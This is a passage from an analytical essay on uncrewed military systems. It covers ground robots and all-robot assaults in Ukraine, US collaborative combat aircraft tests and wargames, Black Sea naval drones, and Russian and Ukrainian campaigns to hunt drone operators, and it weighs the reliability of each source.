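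Vivdych also gave a lower figure from Ukraine's General Staff, which had counted 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022. A smaller total over a much longer period suggests the two bodies count different things. A drone can strike a robot without destroying it, and two drone crews can hit the same robot.

The claim that Russian troops have gone back to supply runs comes only from Ukraine, but it is plausible. A forward position still needs water when its robots are destroyed, so someone has to carry it. If the claim is true, the robots had been keeping Russian soldiers off the road, and that protection lasts only as long as the supply of robots does.

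### Robots in the assault

Armed robots are much rarer, and most of what is known about them comes from the units that use them. In late 2024, the Khartiia Brigade, part of Ukraine's National Guard, carried out what it calls the first assault by machines alone on the Kharkiv front. It used several dozen aircraft and ground robots, some weighing hundreds of kilograms, with human operators in constant contact with one another. One robot fired a machine gun, and another, packed with explosives, blew up part of the Russian defences. The blast also cleared trees that had hidden the position from Ukrainian drones.

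*Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, a set of interviews by UNITED24 Media, describes a follow-up assault in which Khartiia gained a foothold. The brigade has kept many details secret, and it is unclear who took part in that second attack. The first attack was meant to open the way for an advance. A sergeant said Russian fire destroyed none of the machines. The ground caused more trouble, as one robot got stuck and another bogged down on the way back. No Russian account is available to check any of this.

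In 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade took prisoners with robots. James Mingus, a former vice chief of staff of the US Army, and Lt. Col. Maggie Harris describe the operation in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Aerial drones struck a fortified position near Kharkiv, an explosive robot broke through its defences, and the Russians surrendered as a second robot approached. The brigade's robots are remotely operated, so an operator could almost certainly see the surrender through the camera and hold fire, though Mingus and Harris write that the soldiers surrendered to machines, "not to humans".

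Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the brigade's strike-robot unit, NC13, appears to describe the same attack in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026). He said it also liberated territory, but it is less clear who occupied that territory afterwards. Petraeus and Flanagan also describe a robot assault near Kharkiv, but it may be one of these two operations rather than a third.

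NC13's other early operation is the best evidence that a robot can hold a position without infantry. The unit defended a position for 45 days with a single robot, a Droid TW 12.7 carrying a heavy machine gun. Drones watched from overhead and passed targets to a remote operator, according to Small Wars Journal. But the robot depended on constant air surveillance, and its battery and ammunition limit how long it can fight before someone has to service it. This account again comes from the corps that ran the operation.

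Smaller attacks followed in 2026. In May, three robots from the 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked a Russian shelter. One drew attention while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, a Ukrainian news report about all-robot assaults.

In July an uncrewed boat carried a ground robot to Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea, and released it. Ukrainian commandos had raided the same spit in person two years earlier. The 123rd Brigade, which ran the robot mission, reported that the robot drove ashore and engaged targets. Its machine gun was remotely operated with AI-assisted targeting, and how much of the aiming the software did is unknown. No infantry followed, because this was a raid. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, calls the raid's outcome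 unclear.

Noone also describes an attack north of Dobropillya, where five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and hidden in small buildings. Operators killed all five with three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns. Ukraine did not need troops for the attack, although they may have searched the buildings later. This is the clearest case of machines, rather than infantry, making first contact and completing the attack. The conditions were favourable, as there were only five men and they were cut off in territory that Ukraine held. The account gives only the attackers' side.

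### Operation Vivaldi

Robots played a larger part in Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive near the town of Lyman by the Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade. Tucha estimates that the operation recovered 176 square kilometres, while Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, gives half that, about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres) between March and October.

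Crewed aircraft went in before either robots or infantry. Axe reports that Ukrainian fighters and attack aircraft struck behind the Russian front for months before the first ground manoeuvres. The corps then used robots against individual strongpoints. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said in a statement published in *Must-read* (Revishvili, 2026) that his forces converted old Soviet armoured personnel carriers into explosive robots to break into the strongpoints. *New Vivaldi tactic* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that other robots fired grenade launchers at Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the shelters.

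The corps also used heavy bomber drones to drop explosive robots behind Russian lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines*. 24 Канал writes that after landing, the robots move "autonomously" toward assigned targets. If so, software did some of the driving to destinations that people had already picked.

In *Armored assaults aren't dead*, Axe (2026) credits infantry in armoured trucks with reversing the Russian gains. Robots cleared mines and destroyed bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in after them and hold the ground. This is close to what Sadowski proposed in 2016 and fits Mandle's view that a lasting gain needs soldiers.

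Zinkevych credits NC13's robots with saving 6,000 lives, by which he means the people they replaced on strike missions. He said that destroying a dugout and its defenders might take up to eight soldiers, whereas his unit sent two explosive robots. Most of the soldiers replaced would presumably have survived, so the robots saved fewer than 6,000 lives. The figure also looks high as a count of people replaced, because the unit reports more than 400 strikes, and at eight people each, robots would have replaced 3,200 people in 400 strikes. The unit may also be counting its other missions, which include more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions over nine months.

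### Twenty-eight robots and no infantry

In early November, Russian Telegram channels reported a much larger attack near Lyman by 28 robots from the Third Army Corps. Eighteen carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were meant to explode at Russian positions. Operators steered the robots remotely, and no Ukrainian infantry took part.

The Ukrainian robotic assault near Lyman failed. According to Russian claims reported in 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок*, Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots, and FPV and bomb-dropping drones stopped them. Almost all the details come from the Russian side, as Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* makes clear, and Russian channels had a reason to exaggerate the size of an attack their side had beaten. However, there is some footage of the fighting,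 and Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concludes that the Russian drones won. He doesn't expect the defeat to matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed.

He may be right, and a failed attack that kills none of the attackers is a real advantage. If the robots cost about as much as the Droid, the whole force was worth less than a million dollars, not counting its weapons. But sending more robots may not be enough if Russian drones can find them all on the way. The 28 uncrewed machines sent in November apparently could not advance without coming under drone attack. During Vivaldi, Ukraine had already gained the upper hand in the air. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) relays the Institute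 for the Study of War's assessment that crewed armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications there without coming under drone attack.

### Crewed armour and infantry in 2026

The institute had already noticed crewed armour returning in the spring. Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in the Oleksandrivka sector in March, and at least two to five kilometres behind them near Borova in May. The institute judged that bringing such vehicles so close to the Russian kill zone had been impossible in 2025. Neither side holds a continuous line and their positions are mixed together, so these distances are less dramatic than they sound.

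Ukraine first struck Russian air defences, supply routes and drone crews, and intercepted more Russian drones. The institute thinks this gave Ukraine temporary control of the air at low altitude, which allowed crews to advance. It thinks Russia's loss of access to the Starlink satellite network in February helped but was not the main cause. Aerial drones went first, followed by crewed vehicles, and ground robots have little part in the institute's explanation.

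Russian crews fared worse without that protection. On 6 March, Ukraine's Third Army Corps claimed that its drones and artillery had broken up a Russian armoured column near Lyman (Euromaidan Press, *The era of Russian armored assaults is over*, 2026). Ukrainian crewed armour advanced that same month, and the likeliest reason for the difference is which side's drones controlled the sky.

The institute wrote that neither side could yet turn local gains into a large breakthrough, and it expected Russia to find countermeasures. It also wanted Ukraine's partners to send more help, so it had some reason to present the change as a brief opportunity. Vivaldi's later success supports the institute's argument, although the institute supplied part of that evidence.

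Very few people hold much of the front. Livingstone (2026) reported in February, in *'We don't have infantry'*, that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres. Many front-line units had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised soldiers. Drones, ground robots, sensors, mines and artillery were doing much of the work that infantry used to do. This partly answers Mandle's argument that a shortage of soldiers proves machines can't replace them. Machines had replaced many soldiers, but commanders still kept a few in place and wanted more.

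Andrii Mishchenko, a Ukrainian assault battalion commander, said in Ukrinform's *Andrii 'Old Man' Mishchenko, CODE 9.2 Assault Battalion Commander* that drones could kill every enemy soldier across 10 or 15 kilometres, but this would leave only a dead zone that belonged to nobody. Unless Ukrainian infantry moved in soon, he said, the enemy would come back and retake it.

Russia has mostly sent people first. Since 2025 its main form of attack has been infiltration. One to three soldiers at a time cross the kill zone, using basements, tunnels and other cover. Those who survive gather behind Ukrainian positions until there are enough to attack. A Ukrainian brigade said Russian troops were still trying this near Lyman in late November, in groups of two to four (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*). A very small group on foot may be harder to find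 than a robot, and the Russian command has accepted heavy losses among the soldiers it sends.

### The jobs machines have taken over

In Ukrainian units with enough robots, machines now go first on exposed supply and evacuation routes. This is the firmest finding because the same pattern appears across many missions and in several units. During Vivaldi, robots also led in clearing mines and breaking into bunkers. A human operator can steer a robot to a known bunker and blow it up, so the robot has to do little more than get there.

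The other assaults are too few, and the evidence for them comes too largely from one side, to show that robots can routinely replace infantry in an attack. Robots can kill a small isolated group or guard one position if they have good communication links and drones overhead. Soldiers still mostly have to search a captured trench, deal with any survivors and stay there for months. Better software could change this, but Noone reports that even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the lines. Ground robots that go ahead of Ukrainian soldiers still depend on people to steer them.

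## Uncrewed aircraft and vessels ahead of crewed ones

Terrain causes much of the trouble for ground robots. Aircraft and boats have far less to run into or get stuck in, so software can do more of the steering. Mandle's point that lasting gains need soldiers also applies much less to air forces, because they don't have to occupy the space they clear. Fighters clear a stretch of sky for an hour or two, other aircraft use it, and then they all return to base. Navies are somewhere in between, because a fleet can leave a patch of sea empty, but someone may still have to escort merchant ships through it or search them.

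It should therefore be easier to put machines first in the air and at sea. Uncrewed boats have already sunk warships, but the evidence for uncrewed jets that fly with fighters comes from tests and wargames.

### How an uncrewed jet works with a fighter

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies missions with crewed fighters and costs much less than they do. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024), a study for the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, puts the price at between a few million and tens of millions of dollars. It also reports that an Air Force advisory board wanted a CCA to take "high level direction" from a pilot and then carry it out by itself.

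Suppose the pilot of an F-22, a stealth fighter, sends two CCAs 80 kilometres ahead. One searches with its radar, which gives away its position, while the F-22 keeps its own radar off. When the searching CCA makes first contact with an enemy fighter, it sends the target's position and course to the pilot, who is still well behind and orders the other CCA to fire.

Mitchell Institute's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Operations* (2024), a briefing on a wargame, explains the appeal of sending uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) ahead of crewed fighters. Chinese fighters with very long-range missiles may be able to shoot before an American pilot can detect them. A sensor on a CCA further forward gives the pilot a chance to shoot first. Other CCAs may carry only a jammer, or no useful payload if they are decoys.

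US Air Force policy is that a person approves every shot. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which announced the first missile firing by one of its CCAs, the Air Force wrote that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quoted General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

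These statements are compatible if the pilot picks a particular enemy aircraft and the software only handles the steps of launching a missile at it. They would be hard to reconcile if the parameters were an area and a type of target, because the software would then be choosing whom to shoot, and the CCA would be an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition.

Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes an executive at Anduril, which makes the aircraft, on how the test worked. The company's software took in a target track, a human operator told the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. The executive called it a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike, so the operator was probably not in a fighter close by.

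A CCA that loses contact cannot get permission to fire, so under the Air Force's policy it should not fire its missiles. It could still fly home, circle until the link returns, or go on jamming and acting as a decoy, and someone has to choose between these before take-off. Older remotely operated drones usually fly a pre-set route when they lose their link. The choice is harder when a CCA receives an order to attack and then loses its link on the way to its firing position. If it carries on, a person will have chosen the target, but nobody can call off the attack if the target turns out to be an airliner.

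### Missile tests and production orders

The US Air Force ordered its first collaborative combat aircraft into production before any of them had fired a missile or taken orders from a fighter pilot in flight. In June 2026 it gave contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44 (test versions are designated YFQ). The YFQ-44A fired its first missile in July. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that crewed fighters flew beside both types that summer without controlling them. In early October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level orders, and its software carried them out in a series of manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot directed only one aircraft, but the concept depends on directing several.

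The Air Force has not settled on the main software either. It buys the software separately from the aircraft, and *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes a competition between Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, with a primary supplier due by summer 2027. Any approved supplier's software should run on either aircraft. This is a sensible way to buy software, but a pilot could learn how a CCA behaves and then find that an update has changed it.

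At the end of November, the YFQ-42A also fired a missile, from an internal bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that carrying weapons internally makes an aircraft harder to see on radar, and he expects CCAs to fly at the leading edge of combat. But this missile, like the YFQ-44A's, flew at a target that existed only as data, which Stassis (2026) calls a digital target in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The American tests therefore show that the aircraft can launch a missile on command, but not yet that they can find and hit an enemy.

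Planned numbers have grown quickly. In June the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) by the end of the decade, and eventually about 1,000. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, plus another 500 drones to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). In July, Defense One's *Up to six designs could move ahead* (2026) reported that up to six designs for a second batch could reach the prototype stage next year.

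Turkey and Australia have gone further by firing at real targets. In December 2025, according to Trevithick, a Turkish Kizilelma drone launched two air-to-air missiles, one of which shot down a real target drone. Later that month, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an American AIM-120. Boeing says a crewed F/A-18F fighter tracked the target, an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft approved the shot, and the MQ-28 fired.

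China has comparable aircraft. It displayed several fighter-sized uncrewed jets at its September 2025 military parade and later released footage of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying in formation with a crewed J-20 fighter. The footage is weak evidence that the two aircraft can work together, because American fighters also flew in formation with Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) months before a pilot controlled one.

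### What planners did with them in wargames

In July 2023 the Mitchell Institute asked three teams from the Air Force and the defence industry to win control of the air in an imaginary war over Taiwan in 2030. One team had to suppress the air defences of three groups of Chinese warships. Another had to clear Chinese fighters from the path of an allied strike, and the third had to protect tankers and radar aircraft from long-range missiles. Each team planned the first two days and then the next two weeks, choosing from a list of notional CCA designs. A red team played the Chinese military and looked for ways to stop the other three.

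All three teams sent in large numbers of CCAs first. The team clearing the way for the strike used an opening wave to confuse the defences, absorb missiles and provoke the Chinese into revealing themselves. Stealth fighters and more CCAs then attacked whatever the opening wave had exposed. The team protecting the tankers used a similar approach, hoping to provoke Chinese ships that were keeping their radars silent.

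The planners began with cheap aircraft that they were willing to lose. Rockets launched some of them without runways from dispersed sites in the Philippines and Japan's Ryukyu Islands. B-52 bombers and F-15EX fighters released others from beyond the range of Chinese air defences. After the first few days, the teams shifted to more expensive CCAs that carried more weapons and could land and fly again.

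Gunzinger and colleagues argue that an opponent has no reliable way to tell which CCAs carry missiles and so must treat them all as threats. This is more convincing in the air, where a radar operator sees a fast jet and has minutes to decide, than on land, where a defender may recognise a cheap robot and let it pass. The economics are less clear, because a decoy that costs several million dollars may cost more than the missile that destroys it. Losing the decoy is still a good trade if the missile is scarce, or if firing it reveals a launcher that American aircraft then destroy.

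The study's conclusions rest on the planners' choices. Those choices are good evidence of what experienced officers would try, but much weaker evidence that it would work, because the organisers set the range and reliability of the notional aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* relays the participants' view that large numbers of CCAs made China use up its missiles, but their opponent was a red team, not the Chinese military.

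The experts also all agreed that CCAs would not reduce the number of modern crewed fighters the Air Force needs. However, the game was unlikely to show otherwise. One of its set questions was how CCAs could operate with crewed fighters to fill gaps in the force, so the experts did not have to test how an uncrewed force would perform alone.

The study's recommendation to buy both drones and fighters, out of a larger budget, also suits its sponsors. Defense One (2024) noted that defence companies fund the Mitchell Institute, which is affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association. *Research Report Release* lists executives from Kratos and General Atomics, which both make uncrewed aircraft, among the speakers at the study's launch. There is less reason to suspect bias in the order of attack, because a sponsor can sell a CCA whether it flies in front of the fighter or beside it.

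The institute has taken the same position in later work. In a logistics study, the Mitchell Institute (2025) warned against treating CCAs as "cheap fighters" that could replace crewed ones, and noted that they also need fuel, munitions and ground crews. Another of its games compared two force mixes against China, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reports that neither could sustain a long war because both lost aircraft too fast. Sending uncrewed aircraft first may save pilots in the opening days, but it doesn't fix a shortage of aircraft if the uncrewed ones run out too.

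### Why keep a pilot nearby?

The Air Force will initially pair its CCAs only with the F-22, according to D'Urso. A pilot in a nearby cockpit can use a short, direct link, which is harder to jam than a long one through a satellite. The pilot can also keep making decisions when headquarters cannot be reached.

Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, describes imaginary missions of this kind. In one, an F-35 leads MQ-28s against enemy air defences. An MQ-28 recommends a change of formation to deal with a new threat, and the mission commander in the F-35 sets limits on the change and lets the drones make small manoeuvres on their own. The drones occupy the enemy's radars while the crewed fighters attack, and the commander keeps the authority to use lethal force. In another mission, F-35 pilots lose contact with their headquarters, weigh the threats and the risk to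 bystanders from what they can see in the cockpit, and decide for themselves to go on. The missions, in which everything works, illustrate how the arrangement should work rather than test it.

A pilot does not strictly have to fly near a drone to direct it. In one General Atomics test, a pilot sat in a parked F-35 and used a tablet to send commands to an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone, beyond line of sight (*F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*). *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* describes an F-22 pilot directing the same type of drone from the air in October 2025. If a tablet on the ground is enough, then flying the pilot toward the enemy is a choice, made mostly to protect the link to the drone.

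Keeping the crew close to the CCAs puts some of the risk back on the crew. If the F-22 described earlier is 80 kilometres behind its CCAs when they meet Chinese fighters 150 kilometres further on, its pilot is 230 kilometres from the enemy. That is within the range of 300 kilometres or more that outside analysts commonly credit to China's PL-17 missile. The pilot's transmissions may also help the enemy find the F-22. The aircraft is an especially valuable target, and more so the more armed CCAs its pilot directs, because shooting it down could leave them all with nobody to approve their shots.

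Some of the wargame's participants wanted CCAs to work with other uncrewed aircraft as well as support crewed ones. That would let pilots stay back, but Gunzinger and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more advanced autonomy and makes each aircraft more expensive. It would also make it harder to maintain the policy that a person decides every shot.

### Ukraine's boats in the Black Sea

Ukraine scuttled its only frigate early in the 2022 invasion and has had few large warships since, so its uncrewed boats mostly attacked on their own, never ahead of a crewed fleet. A typical one, the Magura V5, is about five and a half metres long, sits low in the water and carries explosives in its hull. An operator far away steers it through a camera and a satellite link until it hits the side of a ship.

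In less than five weeks in early 2024, these boats sank the missile corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergei Kotov. They attacked in groups, so gunners who stopped one boat still faced others. Russia sent helicopters and jets to hunt the boats, and Ukraine responded by arming some boats with anti-aircraft missiles. Ukraine's military intelligence service claimed to have shot down a Mi-8 helicopter in December 2024 and two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. An operator selects the aircraft, and the missile homes in on it by itself.

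Russia moved much of its fleet from Crimea east to Novorossiysk because of both Ukraine's uncrewed boats and its shore-based and air-launched missiles, which sank the cruiser Moskva and wrecked ships in dock. The campaign is still the clearest success in any kind of warfare for sending machines first. The uncrewed boats made first contact and finished the attack, and Ukraine achieved its aim of keeping Russian warships away from its ports without sending sailors to occupy anything.

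Their success has not removed the need for operators. Ryan and Hinote note in *Uncrewed Systems and the Transformation of U.S. Warfighting Capacity* that semisubmersible sea drones still needed at least one operator each, and often more, which they consider expensive and tactically vulnerable. The Black Sea also suits small boats, because the targets are a few hundred kilometres from Ukrainian-held shores. Russia now uses naval drones too, and in August 2025 one hit the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship Simferopol at the mouth of the Danube.

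### Larger vessels in the Pacific

The US Navy has a large crewed fleet to protect and an ocean to cross, and its plans from around 2020 divided the work of uncrewed vessels by size. Medium vessels would scout ahead with sensors and jammers, while large ones would carry extra missiles and stay closer to the destroyers that controlled them. One prototype, the Ranger, fired an SM-6 missile from a container in 2021, and it and three other prototypes spent several months in the western Pacific in 2023. In 2025 the Navy moved toward a simpler family of craft that could carry sensors and jammers or missiles in containers. None of this is combat experience, and a container full of missiles is too valuable to use for absorbing enemy fire.

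Engine maintenance is a serious obstacle for large uncrewed vessels. On a crewed ship, sailors regularly change filters and fix leaks. Before letting the Navy buy large uncrewed vessels, Congress required it to show that their machinery could run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without anyone working on it. The trip from San Diego to Guam is about 5,400 nautical miles and takes more than 22 days at ten knots. A vessel that barely met the requirement could get there and work for about a week before it needed a mechanic. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to remove the need for a mechanic on board with the Defiant, a 55-metre vessel with no accommodation for people.

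An uncrewed ship also has nobody aboard to stop another ship from towing it away. In August 2022 an Iranian ship towed a small American sail drone in the Persian Gulf, and released it after the US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter. In this case the crewed ship followed the drone to rescue it. Uncrewed vessels can also rescue people, as the drone boat reportedly did with the F-16 pilot.

Boarding still requires people to climb onto a suspicious freighter, read its papers, open the containers and decide whether to detain the crew. The law of the sea also defines a warship as a vessel with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Lawyers disagree about whether a remote commander and crew meet that definition, and the answer affects whether an uncrewed vessel can lawfully stop and search another ship. After a battle, each side must take all possible measures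 to collect shipwrecked sailors. An uncrewed boat that destroys itself in an attack can't do this, so the duty falls on whoever sent it and on any ships they have nearby.

### Land, air and sea compared

| | Machines lead | Machines accompany | Machines follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Clearing mines, blowing up bunkers, a few assaults | Guarding a position under friendly drones | Bringing supplies to soldiers already in place and evacuating the wounded |
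| Air | CCAs as decoys, jammers and forward sensors, so far in tests and wargames | CCAs carrying extra missiles for a fighter | Planned uncrewed tankers that refuel crewed jets |
| Sea | Explosive boats in combat, scouting vessels in US plans | Missile-carrying vessels near destroyers | Recovering people from the water |

Clutter explains only part of the difference. Open water helps a boat reach its target, but Ukraine's boats also had an easier job than a ground robot, because sinking a ship completes the task, while a trench still has to be occupied after its defenders are killed. Machines can go first without people following them when the aim is to destroy something or keep it away, but people eventually have to go in to hold a village, inspect a cargo or take prisoners.

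Commanders may still hold back uncrewed systems that are expensive. A small explosive boat is cheap enough to lose by the dozen, but a CCA that can keep up with a fighter, or a vessel that can cross the Pacific, costs much more. The wargame planners avoided this problem for the first few days by choosing the cheapest designs on the list. The two aircraft that the Air Force has ordered into production are recoverable jets, so a commander will have some reason to want them back.

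## Why operators are moving back, and how far they can go

An army may struggle to replace drone operators even if its drones are cheap to replace, a Ukrainian operator says in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025). One operator can fly many attacks, so killing an operator prevents more damage than shooting down a single drone. Orion, a Ukrainian drone unit, says in Censor.NET's *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet* that operators were already in as much danger as infantry during the fighting for Bakhmut in 2022. Both sides have since become better at finding operators, and many operators have moved away from the front.

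### How hunters find an operator

The operator of a radio-controlled drone needs an antenna on the ground to send commands. Receivers in two places can each measure the direction the antenna's signal comes from, and the antenna is where lines drawn in those directions cross. By October 2023, Russian forces were firing everything they had at pilots whose electronic trail they detected, a Ukrainian operator said in Business Insider's *Russians are hunting the Ukrainian drone pilots destroying their tanks* (2023).

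A fibre-optic drone exchanges video and commands through a thin cable, so its crew can control it without emitting a radio signal. The enemy can still find the crew by watching where drones take off or following the pickup that brings batteries to the dugout. Vladyslav, a Ukrainian drone commander, told CNN that his unit searches for antennas, satellite terminals and dugouts and then strikes them (Lister and Gak, *Russia's drone revolution heaps pressure on Ukrainian defenses*).

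The cable also gives the enemy more reason to attack operators, because a fibre-optic drone can't be jammed and there are few other ways to stop it. Ukraine planned such attacks in June 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia’s drone nests* (2025) described Russian operators working in dugouts just a few kilometres from the front.

Forces that hunt drone operators can succeed without killing them, by making them move back. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, found that Russia wanted to push Ukrainian operators back, which shortens their drones' reach and leaves fewer drones watching the front. If a drone can fly 20 kilometres from its antenna, an operator five kilometres behind the front can strike 15 kilometres beyond it, but only five kilometres beyond it after moving back to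 15.

### Rubicon

Russia's best-known units for hunting operators belong to Rubicon, a drone centre that Defence Minister Andrei Belousov founded on 2 August 2024. According to *Inside Rubicon* (2026), by the American think tank FPRI, the centre develops drones, trains instructors and sends its own combat detachments to the most important parts of the front. A standard detachment has grown from 149 posts in early 2025 to 474. It has FPV teams, longer-range strike teams, reconnaissance crews and a 29-person counter-drone group with teams for radar, jamming and searching for radio signals. Because one commander controls all of them, the people who find an operator don't have to ask another unit to attack.

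Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, helped cut Ukraine's supply lines in Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukraine had partly occupied. From February 2025 it also systematically targeted drone operators, according to RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*. In it, Rob Lee, an FPRI analyst who often visits the front, said one Ukrainian brigade had reported losing up to 70 percent of its operators in a week.

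This is the most alarming figure available, but it is weak evidence of Rubicon's usual results. Lee was relaying the brigade's own estimate for one location, and the report does not name the brigade or give the number of operators. "Losing" may include the wounded, and the week was probably exceptional. A battalion commander in the 93rd Brigade told CNN that his unit had lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment within a week, but he was describing losses of equipment, not operators.

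Rubicon's published results are also mostly about targets other than operators. It released footage of 31 strikes in January 2025 and 2,246 in November, according to *Deadly, elite, and scaling* in the Kyiv Independent, though the newspaper could not verify each one. LostArmour, a pro-Russian tracking site, calculated that more than 25 percent of Rubicon's strikes targeted drones and another 15 percent radar, communications and jamming equipment. A New York Times analysis found 97 percent of LostArmour's entries accurate. But even genuine footage leaves out the attacks that missed, and an FPV drone's video ends at impact, so it can't show how many people died in a dugout.

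According to Forces News, RUSI's Justin Bronk reported that more operators died one summer, apparently in 2025, as Russia attacked their hiding places. Together with the accounts from Ukrainian units, this makes it fairly clear that Russia's hunting of operators worked, though the number it killed is unknown.

Ukraine responded with its own campaign to kill Rubicon's operators, under way by August 2025, which the Institute for the Study of War judged had greatly weakened the unit by early 2026. The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps said in Zoria (2026), *Russia’s Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*, that during Operation Vivaldi the corps used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found. Rapid growth also hurt Rubicon, which expanded from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. FPRI reports that it lowered its standards to do so.

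### Why a short retreat stops working

The kill zone was originally about 5 to 10 kilometres deep, according to The Strategist's *Beyond the front line* (2026). By August 2025, RBC-Ukraine put it at up to 15 kilometres on each side of the front. In May 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, estimated 25 kilometres in LB.ua's *A 25-km exclusion zone on both sides* (2026).

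On these figures, an operator 12 kilometres behind the front was at first just outside the zone. By May 2026 the same position was 13 kilometres inside it, and the operator would have had to move back to 25 kilometres, more than double the original distance, even to reach the edge.

Operators farther from the front face less danger, but they are still targeted. FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how one Russian army near Kupiansk divided up its drone crews in summer 2025. At least 100 crews covered the first five kilometres behind Ukraine's forward troops, and up to 60 covered the first 25 kilometres. Only eight covered the band from 25 to 35 kilometres, but they had longer-range drones, and their priority targets included drone launch sites. An operator who moved from 20 kilometres back to 30 would therefore have faced far fewer crews.

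New equipment can quickly undo that advantage. In January 2026, after Russia put Starlink satellite terminals on cheap drones, Rubicon claimed strikes 26 to more than 70 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). SpaceX blocked Russian users on 1 February, which reduced the long-range threat but did not end it.

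Russian operators have the same problem. In November, Ukraine's military said its FP-2 drones had destroyed a Rubicon operators' base in occupied Berdiansk, 107 kilometres from the front (Бурдейная, 2026, *Охота на охотников*). Two days earlier, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day* (Vivdych, 2026) reported strikes on other posts, one of them inside Russia. Russian losses there were still unknown. A permanent base is easier to find than three people in a cellar, so these cases do not mean that every operator 100 kilometres back is in similar danger.

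### Flying from hundreds of kilometres away

Satellite internet lets an operator move farther back without reducing the drone's reach, although the connection adds delay and can fail. The Orion unit has tested it on the Vampire, a heavy six-rotor drone that carries bombs or supplies. A module on the drone receives commands by satellite, so a pilot in western Ukraine needs only a laptop, a control unit and a good connection. Orion says one of its pilots, more than 1,100 kilometres from the front, guided a Vampire to Ukrainian positions and delivered supplies. The unit describes the technology as still under test and does not say how many such flights it has made.

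Ukraine's 425th Assault Regiment, Skelia, had gone further by August. Its engineers built a system from a reprogrammed Wi-Fi router and a Starlink connection. One of them reported in InternetUA's *Вбивати ворога на відстані* (2026) that it had completed more than 100 successful combat flights, both strikes and deliveries. Other units use it too. That amounts to regular use, but the regiment has not said how far away its pilots normally sit.

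Larger strike drones already routinely work this way. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes soldiers of the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment launching the Zozulia, a propeller-driven attack drone the size of a small car. After take-off, pilots who could be anywhere in Ukraine steer it by satellite internet.

The largest numbers for remote piloting come from interceptors. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian Armed Forces pilots down first 1,000 Russian drones* reports, citing the manufacturer Wild Hornets, that Ukrainian crews had shot down more than 1,000 Russian drones with remotely piloted Stings by July. The military began deploying the control system widely in May, and the company gave the air force 160 sets. All Stings together shot down more than 9,000 drones in the first half of the year, so most of their pilots probably still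 flew from near the launch site.

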